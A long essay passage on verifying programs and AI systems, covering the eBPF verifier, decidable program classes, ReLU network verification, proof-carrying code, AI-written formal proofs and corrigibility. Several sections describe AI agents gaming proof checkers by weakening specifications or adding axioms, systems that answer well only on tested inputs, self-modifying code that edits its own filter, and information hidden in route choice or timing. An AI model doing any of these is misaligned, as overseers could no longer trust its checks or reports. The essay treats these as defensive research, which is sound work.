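An experiment by MacDermott and colleagues shows how hard it is to identify a goal from behavior. They used a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along one edge and a rewarded region of one to four squares, and calculated the best policy for each region. As the region grew, the policy's score for the true goal fell, because a large region is easier to reach by accident. When they let the method choose whichever goal fitted best, the score stayed high. The best policy always heads for the nearest rewarded squares, so the narrower goal of reaching only those squares predicted its behavior better than the true goal did.

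*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* argues that this problem is general. A tennis player who wants to win and one who wants to win in under an hour may play identically in every match we watch. For any goal, we can add a condition that has held in every case so far and get a different goal that fits the observed behavior equally well. In Sokoban, "put every box on a target" and "put every box on a target if there are no more than seven boxes" would both fit the tests that Guez and colleagues ran.

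Examining a system's internals doesn't fully settle what its goal is, according to the same paper, because different systems can implement the same goal in different ways and because part of a goal may lie outside the system. For example, a mouse might learn to find cheese by looking for anything yellow. Similarly, the Sokoban network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied receives each target as a red pixel, so no one could tell from its weights whether it aims for targets or for red pixels.

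The paper supports the first of these claims with an experiment on up to 1,000 small networks, each trained on one of two tasks. A classifier given their raw weights did no better than chance at telling which task a network had learned. This is weak evidence that goals can't be found inside networks, because the classifier had to find a pattern that held across separately trained networks without knowing what any weight did. The Sokoban researchers instead looked at what each channel predicted, and this worked on all five networks they tried.

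The argument is right that no measurement selects a single description of a goal. But understanding the mechanism can rule out some descriptions that fit the behavior. Someone who watched the Sokoban network would probably conclude that it prefers short routes, but the weights show that it doesn't compare route lengths at all. Understanding the mechanism also helps us predict what the network would do in new situations. If somebody painted an ordinary floor square red, paths would presumably grow toward it, whatever we called the goal.

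Choosing what to measure is even harder for language models. MacDermott and colleagues point out that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it outputs would tell us little, for the same reason that a bottle cap's perfect score means little. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* describes an alternative that Everitt and colleagues proposed in 2025. They estimate a language model's abilities, calculate the best it could do on a task with those abilities, and compare that with how well it does. This separates a lack of skill from a lack of effort, but the experimenter still chooses the task, so a model with some other goal could score low.

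The paper recommends studying systems in realistic simulations with other agents, without trying to measure their goals. This avoids having to name a goal, but a simulation covers only the situations that someone thought to include.

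## Restricted program classes, from the Linux kernel's verifier to neural networks

Reviewers can't spend years on every program, as researchers did on the Sokoban network, but they can accept only programs from a class whose members are easy to check. The Linux kernel has done this since 2014. The kernel is the core of the operating system, where a single bad memory access can crash the computer. Users can load small programs into it, for example to filter network traffic or enforce security rules. These programs are in a format called eBPF, and the kernel runs one only if a checker called the eBPF verifier approves it.

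*Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2025) lists what the Linux kernel's verifier should guarantee. An approved program must use only memory it has access to, treat data as the right type, release any locks it takes, stay within its stack, and always halt. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts, so the verifier rejects any program it can't follow to the end.

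### How the verifier follows a program

The verifier steps through a program's instructions without running them, and it explores every path. An eBPF program has 11 registers, each holding one 64-bit value. According to *eBPF verifier* in the Linux kernel documentation, the verifier records whether the program has written to each register and whether the register holds a number or the address of some kind of memory. For a number, it also records the smallest and largest possible values and which bits are known. For example, after a program reads one byte from memory into a register, the verifier records the top 56 bits as zero and the other eight as unknown.

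Tests in the program narrow these ranges. If a program tests whether a number is greater than 8, the verifier follows both outcomes, with a minimum of 9 on one path and a maximum of 8 on the other. The verifier rejects a program that reads the thirteenth byte of a network packet without first testing that the packet is long enough, even if every packet that will ever arrive is long enough.

Each test can double the number of paths, so the verifier stops following a path when it reaches an instruction with ranges that lie inside ranges it has already accepted there. Like the closed-set method for five-state Turing machines, this shortcut uses a small description to cover a huge number of possible situations.

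The kernel also limits how much there is to check. *Making Sense of State Pruning*, a talk at the Linux Plumbers Conference (2025), dates the first verifier to September 2014, and for years afterward it rejected every loop. Linux 5.3 introduced bounded loops (*Did you know? eBPF program size limit*, 2023), so the verifier can now accept an ordinary loop if it can follow the repeats to their end. *BPF Design Q&A*, also in the kernel documentation, gives the main limits. A program from a user without special privileges can have at most 4,096 instructions, and the verifier rejects any program it hasn't finished checking after exploring a million instructions. Every branch and repeat counts toward that million. A program also gets only 512 bytes of stack.

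The delayed router would therefore fail eBPF verification for most choices of T. If T ran for a billion steps, or forever, the verifier would reach its limit and reject the router without determining whether T halts.

### Safe programs that the verifier rejects

The verifier often rejects programs that are safe. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives an example of a program that stores two records, one after the other, in an 800-byte buffer. The first record takes up u bytes, where u is between 0 and 800, and the program limits the second to the remaining 800 − u. The records always fit, because u + (800 − u) = 800. But the verifier keeps a separate range for each number and doesn't record how the two are related. Each range goes up to 800, so the verifier calculates that the records could take up 1,600 bytes and rejects the program.

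Jia and colleagues searched the histories of popular eBPF projects and found 72 changes that programmers had made to get past the verifier. In all 72 cases, the original program was safe. The most common change, made 27 times, was to split or simplify a program until it fit within the verifier's limits. Another 22 changes got the compiler to produce instructions that the verifier would accept. One team that wanted to speed up a web cache needed two programs in principle but had to write seven.

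Sometimes the verifier rejects a program because of how it was compiled, not because of a fault in the programmer's code. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) shows a two-line program that adds one to a number and returns the last bit of the result. When it is compiled without optimization, the verifier reports an invalid memory access.

A rejection is therefore weak evidence that a program is unsafe. The kernel's developers accept false alarms because dealing with one takes a programmer an afternoon, while an unsafe program that the verifier misses could crash a server. Some researchers want to reduce false alarms by letting programmers supply a proof when the verifier's own analysis fails.

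### Errors in the verifier

The verifier is itself a large program, and it has bugs. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte, 2026) describes one kind that has affected Linux for more than three years. Suppose a register's known bits show that it holds exactly 15, but the verifier has recorded its range as 0 to 15. The program then tests whether the value is at most 10. The test always fails, but an older version of the verifier checked only the range, so it went on to analyze the impossible branch. There it lowered the register's maximum to 10, then used the known bits to raise the minimum to 15, above the maximum. The verifier eventually detected the contradiction, treated the register as if it could hold any value, and continued.

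Vishwanathan and colleagues say that these contradictions don't affect approved programs, because they arise only in branches that never run. But the verifier can reject a safe program because of code that no run will reach. In one case, it rejected valid networking programs after a machine restarted, and an entire cluster of computers lost its connections. Earlier researchers had formally proved the verifier's rules for branches correct, but they missed the problem because their proofs covered only values that can occur. Vishwanathan and colleagues propose a fast, exact test for contradictory ranges, which adds about 1.5% to the checking time. Linux has already adopted the test's central routine.

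*Heimdall* (2026) describes nine classes of bug in programs that the verifier accepts. Some break memory safety through known security flaws in the verifier, and others are of kinds it doesn't check for. Among 115 programs, an automated tool found 137 places where the code ignored whether a call to the kernel had failed.

These errors matter more when an AI system keeps revising rejected programs, because each new version is another chance to hit a bug in the checker.

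### An approved program can search

The verifier's requirements don't rule out an optimizer. The one-line search for an empty four-by-four floor stores the reachable squares as 16 bits and adds every neighboring square each time it runs. No two squares are more than six moves apart, so a program could contain six copies of the line and record when the destination first appears, in about a hundred eBPF instructions. It would have no loop and would never touch memory outside its registers, so it would break none of the verifier's requirements.

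An eBPF program can also spread a much larger search over many runs. The kernel may run the same program each time a network packet arrives, and the program can leave data in kernel memory for its next run. It could examine a thousand positions per packet, continuing each time from where it stopped. Every run would halt quickly, but there would be no limit on the length of the whole search.

The verifier works as its developers intended. Jia and colleagues point out that safety in eBPF means preventing programming mistakes from crashing or hanging the kernel, and that eBPF no longer tries to protect against hostile users. A reviewer who wants to exclude optimizers needs a different restriction.

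### Classes with easier questions

The table compares six well-known classes of programs. Two programs are equivalent if they give the same output for every input.

| Class | Which questions are decidable | At what cost | Can a member be an optimizer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup tables and decision trees | Any behavioral question with a precise test | One check per table entry; for comparing two trees, one check per pair of endpoints | No, but an earlier search may have supplied the answers |
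| Finite automata | Whether any input leads to a given state; equivalence | At most one check per pair of states, if each step has only one possible outcome | Yes, for small fixed problems |
| Pushdown automata | Whether any input leads to a given state; equivalence only if each step has one possible outcome | Moderate for reaching a state; no practical general method is known for equivalence | Yes, for small fixed problems |
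| LOOP programs | Halting (always yes) and the output for any one input, but not equivalence | A single run may take longer than the age of the universe | Yes |
| Total languages | The same as for LOOP programs | The same | Yes |
| Feed-forward ReLU networks | Whether any input in a given range produces an output in a given range; equivalence | Exponential in the worst case with every known method | Yes, for a fixed number of options |

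A decision tree applies a series of tests to its input and returns a stored answer. Unlike other code without loops, it computes no intermediate results, so it cannot store options while comparing them.

A finite automaton reads its input one symbol at a time and keeps track only of which of a fixed number of states it is in. One with 16 states can follow the warehouse robot through a list of moves of any length. A checker can find out whether a given set of moves can ever take the robot from its starting square to square 7 by tracing the connections between states. With four directions, there are at most 64 connections. The checker can also compare two automata by running them side by side on the same input. If each has 1,000 states, there are a million possible pairs of states. The shortest input on which the automata differ never returns to the same pair, so it has fewer than a million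 symbols, and the checker doesn't need to look at longer inputs.

A pushdown automaton adds a stack of symbols, and it can read and remove only the top one. A robot with a stack can retrace a route of any length by recording each move on the way out and removing it on the way back.

The table lists both kinds of automaton as possible optimizers because their states can store intermediate results for a fixed map. Any program with a fixed amount of memory is also, in principle, a finite automaton, but it usually has far too many states to check.

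Lookup tables are the class of program that most reliably excludes optimizers, but they give the least assurance about behavior. Chess programmers have built tables that give the best possible result for every position with up to seven pieces, more than 400 trillion positions. A program that follows these tables plays such endgames perfectly without looking ahead, because the search was done years earlier on another computer. A reviewer who required tables would therefore get a program that contains no optimizer but plays the same moves as a perfect one.

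### What guaranteed halting leaves open

Albert Meyer and Dennis Ritchie studied LOOP programs in 1967. The language has variables that hold whole numbers, instructions to set a variable to zero, copy it or add one to it, and a loop. The number of repeats is fixed when the loop starts, and nothing inside can change it. Every LOOP program therefore halts. That does not make it harmless or even quick:

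```
y = 1
loop x times:
    loop y times:
        y = y + 1
```

The inner loop doubles y each time, so if x is 30, y ends at 1,073,741,824. One more loop could then test that many chess positions and keep the best. With loops nested three deep, a program can replace y by 2^y on each repeat. Starting from 1, five repeats give 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and then 2^65,536, a number with almost 20,000 digits. A program that loops that many times is certain to halt, but far too late for anyone to observe it.

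Guaranteed halting also doesn't make equivalence decidable when there are infinitely many possible inputs. Take any program T and input I, and consider this program:

```
watch(n):
    run T on I for n steps
    if T has halted: return 1
    otherwise: return 0
```

A LOOP program can simulate a Turing machine T on input I for n steps, returning 1 if T halts within those steps and 0 otherwise, because n fixes the number of repeats in advance. This program is equivalent to one that always returns 0 exactly when T never halts on I, so a checker that could decide equivalence for LOOP programs would solve the halting problem. Meyer and Ritchie proved that loops nested two deep are enough to make equivalence undecidable.

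Finite automata also accept infinitely many inputs, yet a checker can decide whether two of them are equivalent, because an automaton has a fixed number of states however long its input is. `watch`, however, may need more memory the longer T runs. So a customer who wants decidable questions has to limit the program's inputs or its memory, because a guarantee that it always halts is not enough.

Total languages are more convenient than LOOP but share its limits. Their compilers accept a function only if they can verify that it halts, for example because each recursive call works on a smaller part of the input. The proof checker Coq includes such a language.

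Total languages do exclude one program that causes trouble for reviewers, an interpreter for all of the language's own programs. Suppose such an interpreter existed. We could then write a program that takes the code of a program p, uses the interpreter to run p on p's own code, and adds one to the result. Given its own code, this program would have to return one more than it returns, which is impossible. In a language that allows infinite loops, the program would run forever, but in a total language it must return a result. A reviewer who accepts only programs in a total language will therefore never receive an unrestricted interpreter for that language. The reviewer may still receive one that runs other programs for a limited number of steps, and a high limit allows a long search.

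### Neural networks without loops

A feed-forward network passes numbers through a fixed series of layers, so it always halts. In a ReLU network, each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's numbers, adds a constant, and applies the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero.

The standard verification question is whether any input in a given range can produce an output in a given range. For example, could any reading from the robot's sensors make a network drive the robot faster than two meters per second? Testing can't settle this, because even a single sensor can give a vast number of readings.

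The question is decidable because each unit either passes its sum on or outputs zero. Once we fix which units pass their sums on, the network is a linear function, and a computer can quickly check whether a suitable input exists for that pattern. But a network with 300 units has up to 2^300 patterns.

Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete. It belongs to NP because a correct pattern is short and quick to check. It is as hard as any problem in NP because ReLU units can imitate logic gates. If a and b are 0 or 1, then NOT a is 1 − a, and a AND b is ReLU(a + b − 1). Inputs to a network may also be fractions, but ReLU(x − ½) + ReLU(½ − x) is the distance from x to ½, so for x between 0 and 1, requiring it to equal ½ leaves only 0 and 1. A fast verifier for every ReLU network could therefore quickly determine whether any input makes a circuit output 1, which would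 mean that P equals NP.

As with other results of this kind, particular networks can be much easier to verify. Katz and colleagues verified several properties of 300-unit networks that advise drones on avoiding collisions, using a tool that rules out many patterns at once.

The gates also show that a ReLU network can contain an optimizer. A programmer can write the warehouse search as a circuit and then replace each gate with one or two units. A network can also compare options directly, since the larger of a and b is a + ReLU(b − a). A verifier could prove that such a network never sends the robot through square 7, but no range of inputs and outputs expresses whether the network searches.

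### AI built from verified parts

Melo and colleagues propose choosing a restricted class of programs for AI systems in advance and building each system from verified parts, instead of trying to verify whatever training produces. The basic operations of a neural network all halt, for instance, so any finite stack of layers also halts. A checker can therefore, in principle, run the network on all 2^L inputs of L bits and pass each output to a judge function that approves or disapproves it.

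Because this is impractical for long inputs, Melo and colleagues suggest checking regions of inputs where a network behaves linearly, though there can be exponentially many of those too. They describe limiting the task to around 2^80 possibilities, which they call tractable. At a billion checks per second, that would take about 38 million years.

Their more practical suggestion is to leave the network unverified and have the judge check each output. A filter replaces any output the judge rejects with a harmless one. A router with such a filter could keep the robot out of square 7, as the warehouse interpreter does by discarding moves.

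Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulty is now in defining the judge. For some properties, judging also requires a lot of computation. A judge that approves only shortest routes needs the length of the shortest route, and on an unfamiliar map it would have to search for it. The safety filter would then add an optimizer to the program. A filter that checks only outputs also can't rule out that the program searches.

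Melo and colleagues also warn that an outer loop can remove the guarantee. A language model stops after a fixed number of word fragments, so each reply is finite. But an agent calls the model repeatedly until it reaches some goal, which may never happen. The paperclip program is such a loop. Even if it halts, the judge has approved only the individual replies, not their combined effect. For example, a judge that allows any bank transfer under $1,000 would approve a hundred transfers of $999.

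A counter that stops the agent after, say, 500 calls restores the guarantee that it halts. To cover the transfers too, the judge would have to examine everything the agent has done so far. Melo and colleagues also consider giving the system an objective with a penalty that grows over time until it outweighs any possible reward, so that stopping is always better. This is weaker than a counter, which stops the program regardless of its goal. The penalty works only if the system pursues the objective it was given, and a reviewer would like to find out whether it does.

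### All finite machines and one program

Gumbau Mezquita replies to Melo and colleagues that restricting AI to finite machines that halt moves the problem without solving it. His argument relies on a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950.

In this theorem, a structure is a collection of objects with relations between them, such as the 16 warehouse squares and the relation "is next to". A first-order sentence makes a claim about the objects, using words like "every", "some", "and" and "not". For example, "Every square has another square next to it" is true in some finite structures and false in others. Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can decide, for every first-order sentence, whether it is true in all finite structures.

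The proof again uses the halting problem. For any Turing machine, we can write a sentence that describes a complete run. The objects are moments in time and tape cells, and the relations record the machine's state and each cell's contents at each moment. The sentence is true if every moment follows from the previous one by the machine's rules and the machine eventually halts. If the machine halts, its run is a finite structure in which the sentence is true, and if it never halts, there is no such structure. The sentence's negation is therefore true in all finite structures exactly when the machine never halts.

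Gumbau Mezquita treats structures as possible hardware configurations and the sentence as a safety requirement. On this reading, no general method exists for certifying safety across all configurations, even though each one is finite.

Trakhtenbrot's theorem hardly affects a reviewer with one program on one computer, a case that Gumbau Mezquita himself accepts is decidable. An exhaustive search may be hopelessly long, but the theorem is not about how long a search takes.

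Even if the reviewer needs a guarantee for every size of warehouse, the theorem rules out only a method that works for all sentences, and the reviewer has just one to prove. Mathematicians routinely prove statements about all finite structures. For example, the short proof that breadth-first search finds shortest routes covers floors of every finite size. The theorem does imply that any sound proof system misses some true sentences, and the reviewer's sentence could be one of them, but there is no sign that such sentences are common in ordinary software. The result matters more to a company that wants to sell a checker for all programs on machines of all sizes, though Rice's theorem had already ruled out such a checker.

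### Programs that change themselves

Gumbau Mezquita wants a guarantee about all configurations because an advanced AI might modify itself, so that nobody knows which configuration comes next. He models self-modification as a fixed rule that turns each program into its successor. He proves that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the change leaves its safety status the same. One condition, which is odd for software, is that two programs with the same outputs must have successors with the same outputs, however differently the two programs are written.

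He then concludes that even if we know the current version is safe, no algorithm can tell whether the next one will be. His own example shows that this doesn't follow. In it, "safe" means that a program halts on every input, and the rule replaces each program with one that halts only on input 0. The next version is therefore never safe, and an algorithm that always answers "no" is always right. The undecidable question in the example is whether the current version is safe.

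A similar conclusion does hold for other rules. For example, each router in a set of correct routers could carry the text of some program T and an input I without using them, and its successor could be the delayed router for that T and I. Predicting in every case whether the successor is correct would then solve the halting problem, even though every current router is correct.

A reviewer can simply treat each new version as a new program and not run it until the review is finished. Gumbau Mezquita discusses this option and accepts that it prevents an unchecked version from running during the review. But waiting takes time, and a company that updates its system every hour may not want to do it.

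He also proves that a system can evade any checker that tests only finitely many inputs at each stage. His construction gives good answers to the inputs the checker will test and bad answers to all others. This is a fair warning about testing, but the proof defines a checker as something that sees only the answers to its tests. A reviewer who read the code would find a list of the test inputs and an instruction to give bad answers to all others.

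A reviewer can sometimes certify a system that is still changing, although Gumbau Mezquita claims that in general it must stop changing first. The part of the router behind the filter could rewrite itself every night, and the robot would still never enter square 7. Gumbau Mezquita allows for this when he notes that his theorem may not apply if only certain modifications are possible. But something must actually prevent the program from making other modifications. The eBPF verifier is part of the kernel, where the programs it checks can't normally alter it. An AI-written program that can edit any file on its computer can also edit its filter, and a proof about the filter would then cover only the version that the reviewer saw.

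## Programs delivered with a proof

The eBPF verifier has to work out why a program is safe, and it rejects the program when it can't, as with the two records that exactly fill an 800-byte buffer. With proof-carrying code, the program's supplier does this work instead and attaches a proof that the program obeys the customer's rules. The customer only has to check the proof. An AI system that writes the program can write the proof too.

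The method began with much the same problem that eBPF addresses. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, wanted an operating system to run network filters inside its kernel, even those from untrusted users.

### How proof-carrying code works

Necula (1997), in *Proof-Carrying Code*, sets out the general procedure. For the buffer program it would go as follows.

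1. The customer publishes a safety policy in mathematical form. Here the policy is that the program may write only within the 800 bytes of the buffer.
2. A fixed procedure goes through the code from the last instruction to the first and collects everything that must be true for each instruction to obey the policy. The result is a formula called the verification condition. Here it is that u ≤ 800 and u + (800 − u) ≤ 800 for every u from 0 to 800, where u is the size of the first record.
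3. The supplier proves the formula and writes out every step of the proof.
4. The customer applies the same procedure to the code that arrived, which gives the formula again, and checks each step of the proof against it.
5. If every step is correct, the customer can run the program as often as they like without further checks.

A supplier can't pair a program that violates the policy with a proof that passes the check, because the customer works out the formula to be proved from the code itself. If someone alters the code and the proof and the check still succeeds, the altered program also obeys the policy. The customer therefore doesn't need to know who wrote the program or why.

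Loops take more work because the supplier has to state an invariant for each one, a fact that is true at the start of every pass through the loop. In breadth-first search, one invariant is that every square found so far has its correct distance from the start. Necula considers finding invariants the main difficulty in the general case. The customer doesn't have to find them, and a false invariant does no harm because it leads to a formula that nobody can prove.

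Necula and Lee's proofs took between 1 and 3 milliseconds to check. The filters then ran about ten times faster than equivalent ones for BPF, the predecessor of eBPF, which tested each memory access at run time. An automatic tool found all the proofs for these small programs, but Necula and Lee didn't expect that to work in general. They pointed out that a supplier who can't prove that a memory access is safe can add a test just before it, which makes the program slightly slower but the proof much easier.

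The customer still has to trust the policy, the procedure that generates the formula and the program that checks the proof. Necula estimates that a simple version of the proof checker takes only a couple of pages of code. The eBPF verifier is much larger, and its bugs have let unsafe programs through. Nipkow, Klein and colleagues used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to prove that a formula generator was sound.

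### What happens to undecidability

A proof is a finite list of steps, each of which must be an axiom or follow from earlier steps by a listed rule, so a checker always finishes going through it. This doesn't conflict with Rice's theorem, because the checker doesn't have to judge every program correctly from its code. It rejects any program without a valid proof, even a correct one, so it is sound but not complete. The search for a proof might never end, but the supplier does the searching, and the customer can set a deadline.

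A customer who requires a proof must reject some acceptable programs. Suppose T in the capped router is the program that searches for a contradiction in ZF. If ZF is consistent, the router always returns a shortest route, but ZF can't prove that it does, so a customer who accepts only proofs from ZF must reject it. With stronger axioms, this router would have a proof, but other acceptable programs still would not.

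Gödel's completeness theorem does not guarantee that every safe program has a proof of its safety, though people sometimes argue that it does. The theorem covers only statements that are true in every structure that satisfies the axioms. The claim that the capped router is always right would be true of the ordinary whole numbers but false in some other structures that satisfy the same axioms, so there doesn't have to be a proof.

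Losing this router would matter little to the customer, since an AI system that had to supply a proof could leave T out. A more serious loss is ordinary programs for which a proof exists but nobody finds it, or writing it takes too much work.

### The cost of a proof

CSER gave an operating system as one example when it argued that engineers can verify particular programs. The best-known case is seL4, a small kernel with about 8,700 lines of C. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, report that it took 2.2 person-years to design and write, and 20.5 to prove that the code does what its specification requires. Nine of those person-years went into general tools, and they estimated that the proof for a similar kernel would take only six. The total cost was $362 per line of code, compared with an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for a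 lower level of assurance.

Student projects and other early use had exposed 16 defects in seL4's C code, and verification exposed another 144. According to Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, the proof ran to about 200,000 lines, all written by hand and checked by machine. It did not cover the assembly code or 1,200 lines that run when the computer starts.

AI has since made such proofs much less work to produce. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified xv6, a Unix-like kernel with 6,657 lines of code, in 102 days. Claude agents helped write about 1.6 million lines of definitions and proof for Rocq, the proof checker formerly called Coq. The researchers didn't have to read the proofs, because Rocq checked them, but they had to plan the work in detail. Their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as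 their paper. They found 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the standard mathematical model of the processor.

Two people working every day for 102 days put in less than one person-year of work, while seL4 took about 20. The comparison is rough because the two proofs cover different properties and the later project used a logical framework that didn't exist when work on seL4 began. Still, xv6's developers hadn't designed it for verification, so the result is encouraging for proofs about existing code.

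Results on many smaller programs are more mixed. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues gave language models formal specifications and asked for a program with a proof. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus use automatic solvers for much of the proof, whereas in Lean the model has to do more of it. When the model only had to get an existing Dafny program through the verifier, the success rate rose from 68% to 96% in a year. In *WybeCoder* (2026), GPT-5 solved 64.6% of another set of problems with a Lean-based tool, using 16 agents that could each take up to 32 turns on a problem.

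Most of those tasks involved a single function. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 43 multi-file projects with 2,705 specifications in total. The best agent completed 27 projects, and ten were not completed by any agent. Agents often failed because they tried to prove each specification separately instead of building up facts they could reuse across the project. Sometimes they avoided a difficult proof by writing a simpler program that met the same specification. A reviewer would welcome this, because it means that requiring a proof gives an AI system a reason to keep its code simple.

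### Proving the wrong thing

An AI system judged only on whether a checker accepts its proof might weaken the specification until any program satisfies it, or add the desired conclusion as an axiom. Ye and colleagues guarded against both by copying only the system's permitted changes into a fresh version of the project and rejecting unapproved axioms. They also looked for a subtler trick. Lean lets a programmer give a function one definition for use in proofs and a different one for the computer to run, so a valid proof can be about code that never runs.

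Even without cheating, the specification may fail to express what the customer wants. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of their translated specifications by hand and found a handful that trivial programs could satisfy. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) separates this problem from whether the verifier accepts the program and whether the specification it checked is attached to that program. An automatic test for the attachment took less than 10 milliseconds per component. Whether a specification matches the customer's intention is harder to automate. Ye and colleagues partly addressed this by letting agents prove that a specification was impossible to satisfy. These proofs exposed errors that human reviewers had missed, but they wouldn't expose a specification that requires too little.

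For example, if a user types a command to print "hello world", the theorem about xv6 allows only that output or one of several listed errors. But a computer that never printed anything would also satisfy the theorem. Kaashoek and Zeldovich acknowledge this and note that anyone can run xv6 and see that it does print.

### Requiring proofs from AI systems

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose extending proof-carrying code from ordinary software to the actions of advanced AI. They argue that building AI that provably meets human requirements is the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence. Even an AI that no one understands could recommend an action together with a proof that the action is safe, and people would reject any action that came without a proof.

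In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues describe a family of such proposals with three components: a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that produces a proof or a bound on the risk. They would make developers responsible for providing the guarantee above some level of risk or capability. Tegmark goes further in the talk *Provably Safe AI* and argues that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, much as selling a drug without them is. He also describes an experiment in which a neural network learned to add, an automatic tool extracted its method as a Python program, and a proof in Dafny showed that the program adds any numbers correctly. The proof covers the extracted program, so it protects a customer who runs that program instead of the network.

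Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs need complete rules to reason from, and that physics, chemistry and biology lack such rules. Even with complete rules, he argues, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough to derive strong guarantees. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar complaint about biology, where he thinks the necessary models would take about a thousand years of progress. He welcomes AI that helps people write verified software but doesn't think it can replace work on AI safety. Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes an earlier doubt, Ben Goertzel's worry that a proof about an AI in the real world might become irrelevant the next time physicists revise their theories.

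In a comment on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but drew different conclusions. He expects much more powerful adversaries within a decade, and AI systems that are much better at mathematics. For self-driving cars, he proposes formal models at every level, from the chips to the effects on society, with manufacturers supplying machine-checkable certificates.

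The xv6 proof supports his prediction about mathematics, but it doesn't resolve Dickson's objection. Even the model of the processor, a device designed to follow exact rules, contained an error, and a model of pedestrians would contain many more. A certificate for a car would hold only if its models were accurate, although it would at least list the assumptions that engineers need to test.

Dickson's objection is much weaker against a claim about what a program does inside a computer. Proving that the warehouse router never outputs a move into square 7 requires a model of the processor and a map of the floor, while proving that the robot never injures anyone would also require a model of its brakes and the people around it. Whether a program contains an optimizer is a question about its code, so modeling the physical world is not the main obstacle to answering it.

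### What the specification would state

The main obstacle is that "contains no optimizer" has no accepted formal statement, so the customer can ask only for proofs of other properties that limit what an optimizer could do. The table applies four such properties to the single warehouse with 16 squares.

| Requirement | Lookup table | Search | Interpreter | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns exactly the 256 listed routes | Passes | Passes | Passes only with a fixed, suitable data file | Wrong routes, including any that appear only on a certain date |
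| Uses at most 30 instructions per request | Passes | Fails | Fails for most files | Searches that need more steps |
| Has no network access | Passes | Passes | Passes if its instructions include no network command | Programs that contact other computers |
| Never runs data as machine code | Passes | Passes | Passes | Programs that write new machine code and run it |

**Exact outputs.** Listing the routes a program must return doesn't rule out a search inside it, but it does prevent the search from affecting which route is returned. Requiring only "a shortest route" is weaker. An empty four-by-four floor has 20 shortest routes between opposite corners, so a router that may return any of them could hide about four bits of information in each trip, or favor routes that serve some other purpose. If the program must handle maps of any size, the customer can't list every route but can still specify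 a single correct answer for each trip, such as the shortest route that comes first in alphabetical order.

A proof about outputs also doesn't cover other things an observer could measure. Klein and colleagues proved that seL4 keeps one program's data confidential from another, but their model doesn't include time, so a program might still pass on information through its running time. A router that returned every listed route could also pass on information by pausing.

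**Time and memory.** A program that takes at most 10,000 steps can't examine more than 10,000 options one at a time, so a proved time limit also limits search. The limit can be very tight in this small warehouse, because looking up the address of a stored route takes a few instructions, while even the one-line version of breadth-first search needs about a hundred on an empty floor. The customer also has to forbid the program from keeping data between requests, or it could spread a long search over many requests.

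The tight limit stops working when the router has to accept new maps. Any correct router then has to read enough of the map to find a shortest route, and a limit that allows this will usually also allow breadth-first search. The customer can still rule out much longer searches, for example by requiring that the number of steps grow no faster than the number of squares.

It is often easy to prove that a program has **no network access**, because a program normally has to request a connection from the operating system, and a proof can show that it never does. All three routers can meet this requirement. The paperclip program would fail if it called its language model over a network. The requirement doesn't make a search smaller, but it limits where the results can go, at least until somebody copies the router's output to another computer.

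**No data as code.** The interpreter meets this requirement because it reads each instruction in its data file and decides what to do, while the processor never runs the file. A customer who wants to exclude interpreters needs a broader rule, but that rule is hard to define because the routes in the lookup table are also lists of instructions for a robot. It is easier to prove a limit on what the file can make the interpreter do. For example, a proof could show that the interpreter outputs at most one move for each entry in the file and never goes back to an earlier entry. Then no file could make it loop, and a file with 20 entries could never start a long search.

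Together, these requirements would make a hidden optimizer in the router nearly harmless. They work because the customer knows the right answers and the router needs very little access to anything else. A customer who wants an AI agent to do open-ended work can't list the right answers, and the agent may need to use a network and run new code, so this customer has to ask for a different kind of guarantee.

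### Proving that an agent accepts correction

One option is to accept that the program is an optimizer and require that people can always correct it or switch it off, a property AI safety researchers call corrigibility. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves that no algorithm can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. The proof works like the delayed router example, with a forbidden action in place of the route search. Nayebi adds that a more powerful overseer wouldn't remove the limit if the agents could consult the overseer too.

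He sees three ways to proceed: restrict the class of agents, accept statistical guarantees, or rely on layers of incentives, detection and response. He doubts that people will restrict the agents they build, so he limits the guarantee to a fixed number of steps. He claims that a fast randomized algorithm can decide whether the chance of a violation within those steps is zero. The developer could also convince an outside auditor of the answer without revealing the agent's weights.

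A time limit makes the question decidable for an agent whose possible runs can be listed, but the claim about speed seems too strong. Suppose an agent picks a random input for a circuit and commits a violation if the circuit outputs 1. The chance of a violation is zero exactly when no input makes the circuit output 1. A fast way to recognize a chance of exactly zero would therefore give a fast randomized method for every problem in NP, which most computer scientists think is impossible. A tester can quickly run the agent many times, but this can show only that violations are probably rare, not that they never happen.

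Nayebi also proposes an agent that is corrigible by design. It has five objectives in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The weights are far enough apart that success at the task can never make up for resisting shutdown. The agent is still an optimizer, but its objective is published, so a reviewer would have information that a reviewer of the paperclip program would lack.

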